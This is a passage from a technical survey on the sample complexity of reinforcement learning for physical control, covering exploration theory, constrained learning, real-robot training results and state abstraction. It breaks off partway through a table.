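where r is the permitted error, T is the length of time, and L limits how fast nearby states can move apart. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of samples by 2<sup>d</sup>, which is 16 for the smallest arm and 256 for the largest.

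In the simulations, plotting the error against the number of samples, N, on logarithmic scales gave roughly straight lines, whose slopes determine how many times more samples are needed to halve the error. For uniform sampling, the fitted slopes were −0.281, −0.209 and −0.166. Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial sampling, in which each new batch of starting states is chosen to expand the set found so far.

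| Arm | State quantities | Worst-case factor to halve the error | Measured factor, uniform sampling | Measured factor, adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two links | 4 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Three links | 6 | 64 | 27 | 13 |
| Four links | 8 | 256 | 65 | 23 |

Each additional link brought two more state variables and multiplied the factor for uniform sampling by about 2.3. This growth is slower than the worst-case rate but still steep. Adversarial sampling lowered all three factors, but the factor still rose with each link.

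Policy learning need not follow the same pattern. Estimating a reachable set requires samples at all of its extremes, including corners that the arm almost never visits. A controller needs good actions only in the states it is likely to meet, and for a trained policy these can occupy a much smaller part of the space. The experiment is still a useful model for measuring growth because it varies the length of a chain of similar parts, keeps the error measure fixed, and fits a slope at each size.

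### What else changes with dimension

The experiments on policy learning do not show how much sample counts change with state dimension alone, because other properties of the task usually change along with it.

Stability affects the number of samples needed, as the four-legged robot and the walker show. The tests of FlashSAC suggested that the number of actions does too, and engineers rarely add state quantities to a robot without adding motors. Most of the humanoid's extra difficulty could therefore come from its 21 action quantities.

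The choice of reward function also had a large effect on how many targets the arm hit in Lewis and colleagues' experiments. Rewarding the arm for getting closer to the target worked better than rewarding it only for arriving, although earlier work on similar tasks had found the opposite. The form of the actions mattered even more. Their program learned when it chose joint positions but learned almost nothing when it chose speeds or torques. A humanoid with a reward that engineers have refined for months may need fewer samples than a small arm with a poorly designed reward.

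Most of these experiments also kept the learning algorithm's settings fixed. Lewis and colleagues used the same network and learning rates for every number of joints, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose their settings on tasks without added variables. Settings that suit a small system may suit a larger one badly, and the measured slowdown would then partly reflect the choice of settings. Retuning at every size would remove this problem, but it takes many training runs, which published sample counts seldom include.

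#### Algorithms that need fewer samples

Better algorithms have also changed which systems seem hard. In the table from Ota and colleagues, PPO (2017) reached almost the same return as SAC (2018) on the walker, which has 17 observed quantities. On the humanoid, which has 376, SAC's return was more than nine times as high. PPO's results alone would suggest that learning becomes very hard between those two robots, but SAC's suggest that it remains possible. TD3, also from 2018, beat SAC on the walker but failed on the humanoid. How sharply difficulty grows with the number of observed quantities therefore depends on the algorithm, even among algorithms of the same age.

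Sample counts for the same tasks have kept falling. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues reported in 2020 that the off-policy algorithm MPO reached top results on many control tasks with about a tenth of the samples that PPO used. By 2026, FlashSAC could match or beat PPO with a quarter of the steps.

Because of this progress, a plot of published sample counts against dimension would be misleading. Researchers tend to move on to larger robots as their algorithms improve, so the largest robots in the plot would have the newest algorithms. In 2019, Lewis and colleagues trained a three-joint arm with 15 observed quantities for 2 million steps, and it failed to learn to reach arbitrary points. In 2026, a humanoid with 123 observed quantities learned to walk in 50 million steps using FlashSAC. The humanoid had about eight times as many observed quantities and was trained for 25 times as many steps, but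 the algorithms also differed, so these ratios are almost no evidence of how dimension affects sample counts.

The measure of success can also depend on which algorithms are tested. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues scored learning speed by adding up the return a program lost before it reached the best policy's level, then dividing by that policy's return. A program that earned half of the best return for 1,000 episodes and then caught up would score 500. But "best" meant the best result from either of their two algorithms, so a better algorithm would change every score.

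### An experiment that would measure the growth

A convincing measurement would need a family of machines that differ in state dimension and as little else as possible. A chain of identical links with a motor at each joint is a good candidate. If the arm moves flat on a table, it cannot fall, so stability stays roughly constant. Each joint adds two state quantities and one action, and every state quantity stays within two steps of a motor, which avoids the long chains of influence that make underactuated systems hard to learn. The arm's total length, the target region, the reward, the control rate and the episode length in seconds would stay the same.

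The experimenter would then set a target in advance, such as 95 per cent of the best possible return, and count the steps each program needs to reach it. Because the equations are known in simulation, a conventional planner could closely estimate the best return without relying on a learning algorithm. Some runs would never reach the target, and the analysis should record these as needing more than the available steps, because dropping them would make the largest arms look easier than they are.

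Measurements have to cover a wide range of state dimensions to distinguish one growth law from another. Suppose one theory predicts that the number of samples grows as d², where d is the state dimension, and another predicts that it grows by 26 per cent with each added state variable. The table compares the two predictions, with the number of samples for the two-joint arm set to 1.

| Joints | State quantities d | Growth as d² | Growth of 26% per quantity |
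|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 645 |

Up to eight joints, the polynomial and exponential curves are almost impossible to tell apart, because two runs with different random seeds can easily differ by more than the gap between 4 and 2.5. At 16 joints the curves differ tenfold. Most of the experiments above covered too narrow a range, or changed too many other things, to separate the two kinds of growth.

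The joint-by-joint series would still mix the effects of states and actions. A second series could keep two motors and connect the other joints with springs, so that only the state grows. Each added link would make the arm more underactuated, so this series would also test the prediction that distance from the motors raises the number of samples more than dimension itself does. A third series could add distractor variables to an arm of fixed size, using both zero-mean noise and variables that follow the arm's actions.

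Each series would need results from several algorithms, with the same amount of tuning at every size and the tuning runs included in the sample count. This would give a growth rate for each algorithm. If newer algorithms had lower rates than older ones, much of the apparent growth in sample count with dimension would be due to the algorithms. If the rates were the same, the growth would more likely be due to the problem.

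Buildings, power grids and lines of cars suit this design even better than arms, because engineers can enlarge them by adding nearly identical parts. An experimenter could extend a row of rooms, each with its own heater, from one room to 32 while keeping the walls between neighbours the same. This would test whether the number of samples depends on the size of the whole network or only on the size of each room's neighbourhood.

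Nearly all of this work could run in simulation, where 16-joint arms are no harder to obtain than two-joint ones. Physical tests at the smaller sizes would show whether the growth rate carries over to real friction, delay and noise. If the two-joint arm needed 100,000 steps, or 33 minutes at 50 steps a second, a single run on a 16-joint arm, without pauses for repairs, would take about a day and a half under the polynomial curve and 15 days under the exponential one.

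## What exploration costs in a physical system

A step count such as 100,000 for a two-joint arm includes both the steps the learner needs to reach states and the steps it needs to estimate what each action does in them. Estimation takes repeated trials to average out noise, and in the worst case the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of states. The number of steps needed to reach states depends on how the learner chooses its actions, and a poor method can make it exponential even in a system with very few states.

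### Twenty states in a row

A system might have 20 states in a row and two actions. In every state, one action is useful and moves the system to the next state, while the other ends the episode and returns the system to the start. The useful action varies from state to state without any pattern. The only reward is 1, for taking the useful action in the last state. Because the system has no noise, trying either action once in a state shows which one is useful there, so the learner has only 20 facts to discover.

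A learner that acts at random gets the reward only if it guesses right 20 times in a row, which happens on average once in 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 episodes. If a real machine took ten seconds to return to the start, the returns alone would take about four months on average before the learner first got the reward.

A better learner repeats the useful actions it already knows and tries something new only when it reaches an unfamiliar state. It learns the useful action in one more state from each failed episode, so it succeeds by the 21st episode, within three and a half minutes.

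| Length of chain | Random actions, average episodes | Seeking untried actions, at most | General guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 21 | 80,000 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 51 | 500,000 |

The last column gives the finite-state bound for a permitted error of a tenth of the maximum return, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Its values are much larger than those in the previous column because the bound also covers noisy systems, where a single trial provides little evidence. Random guessing needs fewer samples than the bound at ten states, but far too many to be practical at 50.

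According to *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016), Whitehead proved in 1991 that Q-learning with occasional random actions can need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal.

Real tasks are usually easier to explore than the chain, because many actions at each step work almost equally well. If 95 per cent of actions were harmless at every step, a random learner would complete 20 steps without a harmful action in 36 per cent of its episodes. Over the 500 steps of a ten-second arm movement, its chance would fall to about one in 140 billion.

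### Optimism about the unknown

Most algorithms with a polynomial guarantee rely on optimism, which means acting as if every uncertain action were as good as the data still allow. The learner either collects the reward it expected or lowers its estimate, so it cannot make the same mistake for long.

UCB-VI, the algorithm that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses to illustrate the principle, adds a bonus to each estimated value:

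$$\bar{Q}(s,a)=\min\Big\{\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar{V}(s')+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SAHT/\delta)}{n(s,a)}},\;1\Big\}.$$

P̂ is the estimated transition probability, V̄ is the optimistic value of the next state, T is the number of episodes and n(s, a) is the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s at that step of the episode. The formula assumes that the total reward of an episode is at most 1. For the 20-state chain with 80,000 episodes and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bonus alone exceeds 1 until the learner has tried the action about 87 times. The size of this bonus is one reason the general guarantee is so far above 21 episodes.

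The bonus influences choices many steps away because V̄ includes the bonuses of later states. An untried action in state 15 raises the value of state 14, which raises the value of state 13, and so on back to the start. The learner therefore heads for state 15 even though it learns nothing from the first 14 steps.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what happens without this foresight. A diver crosses a grid of N rows towards a chest that holds either treasure or a bomb, and every step towards the chest carries a tiny penalty. A learner that maximises its current estimate of reward never goes, because the expected value of the chest is zero and the trip is penalised. A learner that also tries actions for the immediate information they give stops heading for the chest once it has learned which way each action leads from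 the starting cell. A learner that adds random noise to its actions needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> episodes to reach the chest. An optimistic learner assumes the chest holds treasure, so it heads there and finds out what it holds within N episodes.

#### Why deep learning mostly uses noise

Standard deep-learning methods nevertheless explore by adding random noise to the actions, mainly for computational reasons. Optimistic exploration requires a measure of how well the learner knows each state. With a small table of states, the learner can count its visits to each one, but an arm with continuous angles and speeds never returns to exactly the same state. The learner could divide the state space into a grid and count visits to each cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

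Some researchers reward the learner for reaching unusual states, using a density model to estimate how unusual each state is compared with those already visited. Osband and colleagues point out that this works only if the model's measure of similarity suits the task. For example, a robot that stood still while its camera filmed moving clouds would keep being rewarded for unusual images.

Osband and colleagues' alternative is a version of posterior sampling in which, before each episode, the learner draws a random value function that fits the data reasonably well, instead of drawing a whole system. A draw that overrates a distant state sends the learner all the way there, whereas noise that changes at every step mostly cancels out. On the grid this method takes at most about 2N episodes on average. It also works with neural networks, which they tested on balancing a pole on a cart.

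A network that generalises well does not solve the exploration problem by itself. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) shows that on a chain of states, random exploration takes exponentially many episodes whatever features the learner uses to represent values. Until the learner first reaches the end of the chain, it has seen no reward, so it has nothing to generalise from. The low-dimensional structure of a machine's dynamics therefore reduces the number of samples needed for estimation much more reliably than the number needed to find a rare reward.

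### Longer tasks without exploration

A longer task is harder even when there is nothing to explore, because the learner has to work out which of its many actions earned a reward. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect with a toy task. At each step the learner saw a handwritten digit and received a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. The digits were independent of each other and of the learner's answers. Hilton and colleagues made the learner credit each reward to earlier answers too, over a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256 steps.

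They predicted that the variance of the learning signal would have the form

$$\Sigma+\Pi\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right),$$

where Σ is the noise of the task itself and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong answers. More variance requires proportionally more data, so for long horizons the number of samples should follow a straight line in h. The number needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy did follow such a line closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks.

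This linear growth is slow compared with the doubling for every extra state in the chain. With linear growth, a controller that runs at 500 steps a second instead of 50 would need about ten times as many samples, which would take the same number of hours to collect. But the toy task has no states to reach and no consequences to learn, so it measures only the samples needed to assign credit. A robot task also needs samples for exploration.

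### Exploring before the reward is known

Engineers often revise a reward many times before a robot behaves as they want, and training from scratch after each revision wastes data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much data a learner must collect to be ready for any possible reward. The learner first explores without seeing a reward, then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the stored data alone.

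The price is an extra factor of S. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that when the dynamics may change from step to step, every algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case, which matches the best known algorithms. With one known reward the figure is SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>.

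The extra factor arises because the learner now needs the whole transition model, not just the average value of what follows each action. With n trials, the error in that average is about 1/√n. The errors in the S transition probabilities are individually small but add up to about √(S/n), and a reward chosen afterwards can combine them all, for example by being positive only in the states whose probability the learner overestimated. Keeping the total error fixed therefore takes S times as many trials.

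On a physical machine, the factor may be far below S. If one torque can move the two-joint arm into only 16 neighbouring cells, the learner must estimate 16 probabilities for each action instead of 160,000.

#### States too rare to matter

Some states are so hard to reach that no learner could collect enough data there. Jin and colleagues showed that it can ignore them. They call a state at a given step significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least

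$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2SH^2}.$$

There are SH combinations of state and step, and missing one loses at most H reward. Missing all the insignificant ones therefore reduces the expected reward by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH<sup>2</sup>), or half the permitted error. For the two-joint arm with 100 steps and ε = 10, the threshold ε/(2SH<sup>2</sup>) is about three in a billion.

To find the significant states, their algorithm treats reaching each state as a separate task, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Ridel and Cohen reduced the number of samples this step needs by running a single learner whose reward for a state-action pair shrinks with each visit, so that it moves on to pairs it has visited less.

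#### Several known rewards

Covering every possible reward is more than most projects need. If the engineer can list M rewards in advance, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved that

$$\frac{SAH^3\log M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes are enough to find a near-best policy for all of them, apart from further logarithms. Their algorithm keeps one shared model of the dynamics and computes an optimistic value for every reward from it. In each episode it picks one reward at random and acts to maximise it. It then repeats its recent policies to collect fresh data, from which it calculates a cautious value for each reward. Rewards with a large gap between the optimistic and the cautious value become more likely to be picked next. Eight of every nine episodes go to these repeats.

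The table gives the leading terms for the two-joint arm with 9 actions, 100 steps and ε = 10.

| Task | Episodes | Two-joint arm |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Ten known rewards, shared data | SAH<sup>3</sup> log M/ε<sup>2</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Ten known rewards, learned separately | 10 SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
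| Any reward, chosen afterwards | S<sup>2</sup>AH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

The lower sample requirement applies only when the list of rewards is fixed before the data are collected, so it does not apply when an engineer watches the robot and then invents a new reward.

### How engineers avoid exploring

Robot engineers rarely leave a learner to find a distant reward by itself. They change the task to reduce the exploration needed, and the chain example shows how many samples each change saves.

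A shaped reward gives credit for progress towards the goal. If every useful action in the chain earned a small reward, the learner would recognise each one without first having to reach the end. Even a learner that replaced a tenth of its choices with random ones would get through 19 known states in 38 per cent of episodes. Similarly, Lavaei and colleagues' simulated car learned to steer around an accident only when the reward included partial credit. However, a badly chosen shaped reward can reward something other than the task.

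One demonstration of the chain shows the learner all 20 useful actions. On a real robot, small errors soon carry the arm away from the demonstrated path, so the learner still has to practise near that path.

Choosing where episodes start helps too. If an engineer could start the chain in its last state, then in the one before, and so on, the learner would need at most two episodes for each state, or 40 in all. Starting a real machine partway through a task takes a person or a second controller, and may be impossible in a building or a power grid. Options, the actions that last many steps, also shorten the path.

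#### Learning on real robots in 2025 and 2026

With such help, robot arms now learn some tasks within hours. *UniIntervene++* (2026) presents a method that averaged 89.67 per cent success on five real tasks involving precision, contact or soft objects. Training took 18,000 to 82,000 steps per task, or 29 to 131 minutes of effective robot time at about ten steps a second.

The method relies on an automated helper that takes control when the robot seems to need it. The helper and a human operator together controlled 56 per cent of the training steps, so the learner chose its own actions in fewer than half. The operator controlled only 0.77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which a person corrects the robot during training. At those average rates, a person would control the robot for about 71 minutes of a 131-minute run with HIL-SERL and one minute with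 the newer method. An earlier version, *UniIntervene* (2026), cut human interventions by 57 per cent relative to HIL-SERL on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel.

Other recent work shows how little human input can be enough:

- AutoSERL, from *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns from a single demonstration and corrects the robot automatically. It reached 100 per cent success in no more time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.
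- In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the only reward is for success. The operator controlled 15 to 20 per cent of the steps early in training and at most 3 per cent near the end.
- *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses 15 to 30 demonstrations for each task. The training budget was about 8,000 steps for picking up an object or opening a drawer and about 50,000 for a longer task.

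These counts are hundreds of times smaller than the 50 million simulated steps that FlashSAC used for a humanoid, but the tasks are different and these learners started with far more information. The experiments compare methods on one robot, so they don't show how the number of samples grows with state dimension. They also provide little evidence of reliability, because *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* reports only one run for each method and task, citing the hours of robot time each run takes.

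Human help does not always remove the exploration problem. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), two methods that use human help, including HIL-SERL, never learned to hang a decorative knot unaided. The paper attributes this to the large space to explore. Its own method, SiLRI, had a success rate of 100 per cent, but this fell to 53 per cent when the experimenters disturbed the task, mainly because the robot failed to close its gripper above the knot.

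Under disturbance, a method that imitates human corrections fell from 93 to 7 per cent success at closing a bin lid. A learner that has stayed close to good behaviour has little data on how to recover from bad positions, so it must do some of the exploration it skipped in training later.

### Time, wear and danger

On a physical machine, a step that leads to a crash does far more harm than an ordinary step, but each counts as one sample. If every reset of the 20-state chain were a humanoid falling over, random exploration would cause about a million falls and directed exploration at most 20.

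Directed exploration can be dangerous on a real machine because an optimistic learner heads for states it has no data on, and some of those lack data because sensible operators avoid them. Random noise can reach such states only by chance, but the constant small jerks it causes wear gears and joints.

#### Learning under constraints

Theorists usually model safety with a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a reward and one or more costs, such as a cost of 1 whenever a power grid's frequency leaves its permitted range. The learner must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total costs stay within set limits.

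HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, gave an algorithm that can sample any state and action and needs

$$\frac{256\,S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{12(N+2)SAH}{\delta}$$

samples for N constraints. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. For the two-joint arm with a 5 per cent chance of failure, going from no constraints to 100 adds 16 per cent. The growth is this slow because the same transition data serve to estimate the reward and every cost. Each added constraint only requires one more estimate to be right at the same time.

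However, the bound contains S<sup>2</sup>, whereas the best bound without constraints grows as S. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues explain that a learner cannot find the best constrained policy by comparing action values state by state, so their proof needs a model that is accurate for every policy at once. They knew of no lower bound for constrained problems, so it is unclear whether the extra factor of S is necessary. For the arm, that factor is 160,000, far larger than the 16 per cent.

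In experiments on grids of 9 and 25 squares, a second algorithm that learns by acting did better with fewer samples than the first, which samples every state and action equally often. The paper attributes this to the second algorithm concentrating on the states that matter. It also broke the constraints while learning.

#### Safe on average

The guarantee limits the average cost over many episodes, and it allows that average to exceed the limit by up to ε. Suppose a power grid may be outside its frequency range for an average of at most 0.1 steps per episode. A policy that stays within the range for 99 episodes and leaves it for ten steps in the hundredth meets this limit exactly. Those ten steps could trip the breakers and black out a city. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee for individual runs, and they use breakers as an example of why this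 may be unacceptable.

The guarantee also applies to the final policy, while the damage may happen during learning. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) addresses safety during exploration and concludes that it adds almost no samples when the learner explores without a reward. A machine that must never enter certain states still needs a safeguard that acts at every step, such as a backup controller that overrides the learner near the limits. The states beyond those limits then stay unexplored, which does no harm as long as the best policy never needs them.

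## Whether abstraction lowers the total number of samples

A learner with fewer states has fewer places to reach and fewer action effects to estimate, so a good abstraction reduces the cost of exploration as well as the cost of averaging out noise. In the car-following example, keeping only the gap and the relative speed left 400 states out of 3.2 million. But an engineer who already knew how cars behave picked those two quantities. When nobody knows which quantities matter, someone has to find out from data, and those data are samples too. For a single task, abstraction lowers the total only if

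$$N_{\text{build}} + N_{\text{learn}} < N_{\text{direct}}.$$

N<sub>build</sub> is the number of samples needed to find the abstraction, N<sub>learn</sub> is the number the learner then needs with it, and N<sub>direct</sub> is the number a good learner needs without it. If one abstraction serves many tasks, the samples it saves can eventually exceed N<sub>build</sub>. For example, if building it takes as many samples as learning 300 tasks directly, and it halves the samples needed for each later task, it breaks even after 600 tasks.

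### Samples from one abstract state depend on each other

Guarantees for learners that estimate a model of the system, such as R-max, assume that repeated trials of an action in one state are independent, like rolls of the same die. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this assumption can fail when the learner observes only abstract states, even if the abstraction took no samples to build.

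Their counterexample has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 share the abstract state A, state 3 is B and state 4 is C. From state 1 the system moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and from state 2 the probabilities are reversed. B always leads to state 1, and C to state 2.

Starting in state 1, the first visit to A leads to B with probability 0.6, and the second does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the visits were independent, both would lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a move to B returns the system to state 1, where B is again the more likely result. Similarly, a car whose abstract state omits the condition of the road will brake badly many times in a row on a wet afternoon, and those trials provide less information than the same number spread over different days.

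Starre and colleagues repaired the proof by comparing each outcome with its probability in the true state at that step. The learner does not know that probability, but the difference between the outcome and its probability is zero on average, whatever happened before. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, so Azuma's inequality can limit how far their sum is likely to stray from zero, without requiring the samples to be independent. The learner's measured frequencies therefore approach the average over the states in the group, weighted by how often the learner visited each one.

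The new bound requires four times as many trials as the standard one for the same number of states. In the car example, which has 400 abstract states, suppose the errors in the next-state probabilities may add up to at most 0.1, with a 5 per cent chance of failure. The learner then needs about 224,000 trials of each action in each abstract state, instead of 56,000. Without abstraction, the standard formula gives 444 million trials of each action in each of the 3.2 million states, so the fourfold increase is small compared with the reduction from abstraction.

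Starre and colleagues used this result to prove that R-max needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of abstract states. The policy may fall short of the best one by an extra amount that depends on how different the grouped states are. For the car, with a 100-step task and identical rewards within each group, keeping that extra loss to 5 points requires the grouped states' transition probabilities to match to within about 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with a suitable abstraction, so it covers N<sub>learn</sub> but not N<sub>build</sub>.

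### An abstraction that stops a learner from exploring

A looser grouping of states can make a learner lose a guarantee it would otherwise have. Abel proved this with an example of three states in a row. The learner can move between them with the actions "left" and "right" or stay in place with "loop". Looping in the right-hand state gives the highest possible reward at every step, while looping in either of the others gives 0.001.

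The left-hand and middle states have similar action values, as the table shows, so an abstraction that allows differences of up to 0.1 can merge them.

| Action | Value in left-hand state | Value in middle state |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Left | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Loop | 0.87 | 0.91 |

R-max is optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, and in Abel's example it breaks ties between them in the fixed order left, right, loop. From the left-hand state, "left" does nothing, "right" moves it to the middle, "loop" keeps it there, and the next "left" takes it back. This cycle never reaches the right-hand state. Once R-max has tried each action enough times, its model contains no way out of the merged state, so it loops forever and earns a thousandth of the reward it could have earned.

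The abstraction had preserved an optimal policy, which is to go right in the merged state and loop at the end. Bounds on the value lost through abstraction guarantee only that such a policy exists, and a learner can still fail to find it.

The failure depends on the fixed order, since a learner that broke ties at random would soon go right twice in a row. The condition that Starre and colleagues use also excludes this grouping, because going right from the middle state always leaves the merged group and going right from the left-hand state never does. To discover that difference, however, a learner has to try "right" in both states separately, which the abstraction should have made unnecessary.

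### Choosing among candidate abstractions

An engineer may have several plausible abstractions without knowing which is right. If one set of data can test them all, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In general, though, no algorithm can guarantee this. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* that with N candidates, at least one of them exactly right, the worst-case number of samples must grow essentially in proportion to N.

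The proof uses a tree in which the learner turns left or right at each level and receives a reward at only one of the final branches. With 20 levels there are 1,048,576 final branches. Each candidate abstraction picks one of them and, at every level, separates the path to that branch from everything else, so it has only about 40 abstract states. A learner that knew the right candidate would have almost nothing left to learn. But the list contains one candidate for every final branch, so it doesn't help the learner find the reward. Each episode tests only one branch, so the learner needs about half a million episodes on average.

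Candidate abstractions for a physical system are usually easier to test. Every second of driving provides some evidence on whether the second car ahead affects the one in front, so an engineer can test many abstractions with a single log. The saving in samples comes from this overlap in the evidence, as the tree shows, and the engineer cannot assume the overlap exists when the reward is rare.

#### Assumptions that make the choice affordable

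Modi and colleagues then looked for assumptions under which the search would take few samples. They considered nested candidates, where each one only splits the groups of a coarser one, and proved that nesting alone is not enough. In their example, one candidate puts all the final branches of the tree in a single group and the other gives every branch its own group. Either all the branches give a reward half the time, or one branch does so slightly more often. The learner should stop after a few episodes if the coarse grouping is right, but has to search the whole tree if the fine one is. With 20 levels and a permitted error of 0.05, telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 400 million episodes.

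The problem disappears if the learner also knows the best achievable return. It can then start with a coarse grouping, measure the return of the resulting policy, and move to a grouping about twice as fine if the return falls short. Modi and colleagues proved that the cost is then on the order of

$$\frac{d^{3}K^{2}H^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

episodes, apart from logarithms, where d is here the number of groups in the right abstraction. The number of states does not appear. Because the cost of each attempt grows as the cube of the number of groups, the failed attempts together cost only about a seventh as much as the successful one when the sizes double exactly.

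This theorem assumes that the real system is a mixture of K known simulators, in proportions that are constant within each group. An engineer might meet that condition with one simulator for dry roads and one for wet roads. The best return is known for some tasks, such as keeping a pole upright for a whole episode, but not for others, such as heating a building at the lowest cost.

Starre and colleagues point to another assumption, from research on "rich observations", that each observation can come from only one hidden state. For example, a camera can record many images of an arm in the same posture, but each image shows only one posture. Grouping the images by posture gives a true Markov decision process, so the dependence between samples does not arise. The assumption fails when an image leaves out something that matters, such as the speed of the joints.

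### The driving study

Nie and colleagues compared learning with and without an abstract model on three simulated driving tasks. In lane keeping, the controller steers to keep the car centred and straight in its lane. In adaptive cruise control, it sets the car's acceleration to hold a safe distance behind the car ahead. In the intersection task, it chooses speed and direction to cross or turn among other vehicles.

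For each task, Nie and colleagues ran a learner 1,000 times in the simulator, giving it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They used 80 per cent of the data to build the abstract model and the rest to check it. They ran causal discovery algorithms on driving data to see which quantities influence which, and replaced the raw measurements with a few relative ones, such as relative speed and distance. They then cut each measurement into intervals and used a clustering algorithm to merge the resulting cells that had similar rewards and transition probabilities.

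| Task | States before abstraction | After cutting into intervals | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 11,858 | 2,931 | 1,200 to 1,930 |
| Lane keeping | 14,124 | 3,804 | 1,530 to 2,572 |
| Intersection | 20,110 | 4,622 | 2,100 to 3,492 |

In cruise control, the merged model had an average prediction error of 43 to 48, compared with 84 to 110 for an earlier similarity measure that produced the same number of states. The ranges come from four rules for choosing the number of clusters.

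Nie and colleagues also checked the models with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in finite models. For the intersection, the abstract model gave a 19.35 per cent chance of a crash within 60 steps and a 4.50 per cent chance of reaching the destination. The true figures were 20.80 and 4.60 per cent. For cruise control, the abstract model predicted crashes in 0.19 per cent of cases, while a simple grouping by distance predicted them in 0.06 per cent, which was closer to the true figure of zero.

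They then trained a new learner whose action at each step was the average of two suggestions, one from its neural network and one from the abstract model. In all three tasks, this learner's reward rose faster than the same algorithm's did without the abstract model, most clearly in the early episodes.

#### What the driving comparison leaves out

The learning curves plot reward against the number of episodes, but the paper does not state whether that number includes the 1,000 exploratory runs. If it does not, the guided learner had 1,000 more episodes of data than the unguided one. The comparison used TD3 for lane keeping and cruise control and DQN for the intersection. Both algorithms are off-policy, so the unguided learner could have trained on the same stored runs. Without that control, the faster start may come entirely from the extra data rather than from grouping states. Half of each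 action also came from a model that already contained driving experience, so a better first episode is to be expected.

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so cruise control has infinitely many states, and the 11,858 "states" in the comparison are almost certainly the points that the simulator recorded. If so, the reduction to between 10 and 16 per cent of the original number is a ratio of clusters to recorded points. That percentage would fall if the simulator recorded ten times as many points and the abstraction kept the same clusters.

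If each of the 11,858 points is one step, the smallest cruise-control model has about ten samples for each abstract state. Ten samples give a probability only to within about 0.43 at 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which Nie and colleagues also use for their estimates. This is a rough limit for a single probability, and the model's overall predictions were much more accurate.

The experiment supports the claim that a model built from earlier driving data can speed up later learning, but it does not show that abstraction lowered the total number of samples.

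### Learned abstractions on small problems

In Abel's own experiments, the benefit of abstraction depended heavily on whether the state contained irrelevant information. In one experiment, a learner crosses a grid of four connected rooms to reach a goal whose position changes between tasks. Abel added an irrelevant variable, the colour of the cells, which the learner could change by painting. Abstractions built from earlier tasks removed much of this irrelevant information, and Q-learning then collected more reward. In a larger grid without colours, the same method reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made no difference to learning. An abstraction that Abel designed by hand, with one abstract state per room, made learning much worse.

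The building cost does not appear in these learning curves. Abel set the number of earlier tasks by a formula,

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}},$$

and used δ = ε = 0.1, which gives 300 tasks. The method also needs the solution to each of them, and the learning curves then average over 100 tasks. However, the coloured rooms had only three possible goals, so a builder who noticed the repetition would have had just three different tasks to solve. Such a builder would break even after six tasks if the abstraction halved the cost of each one.

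#### Continuous control

*Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (Asadi, Abel and Littman, 2020) trained a neural network to divide a continuous state space into a small number of groups. The training data were states labelled with the actions of a policy that already performed the task well, and the network learned to group states with the same action. Tabular Q-learning then learned the task using the groups as its states. The paper compared this method with Q-learning that used a linear function of the state quantities.

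| Task | State quantities | Samples for building | Q-learning with the abstraction | Linear Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
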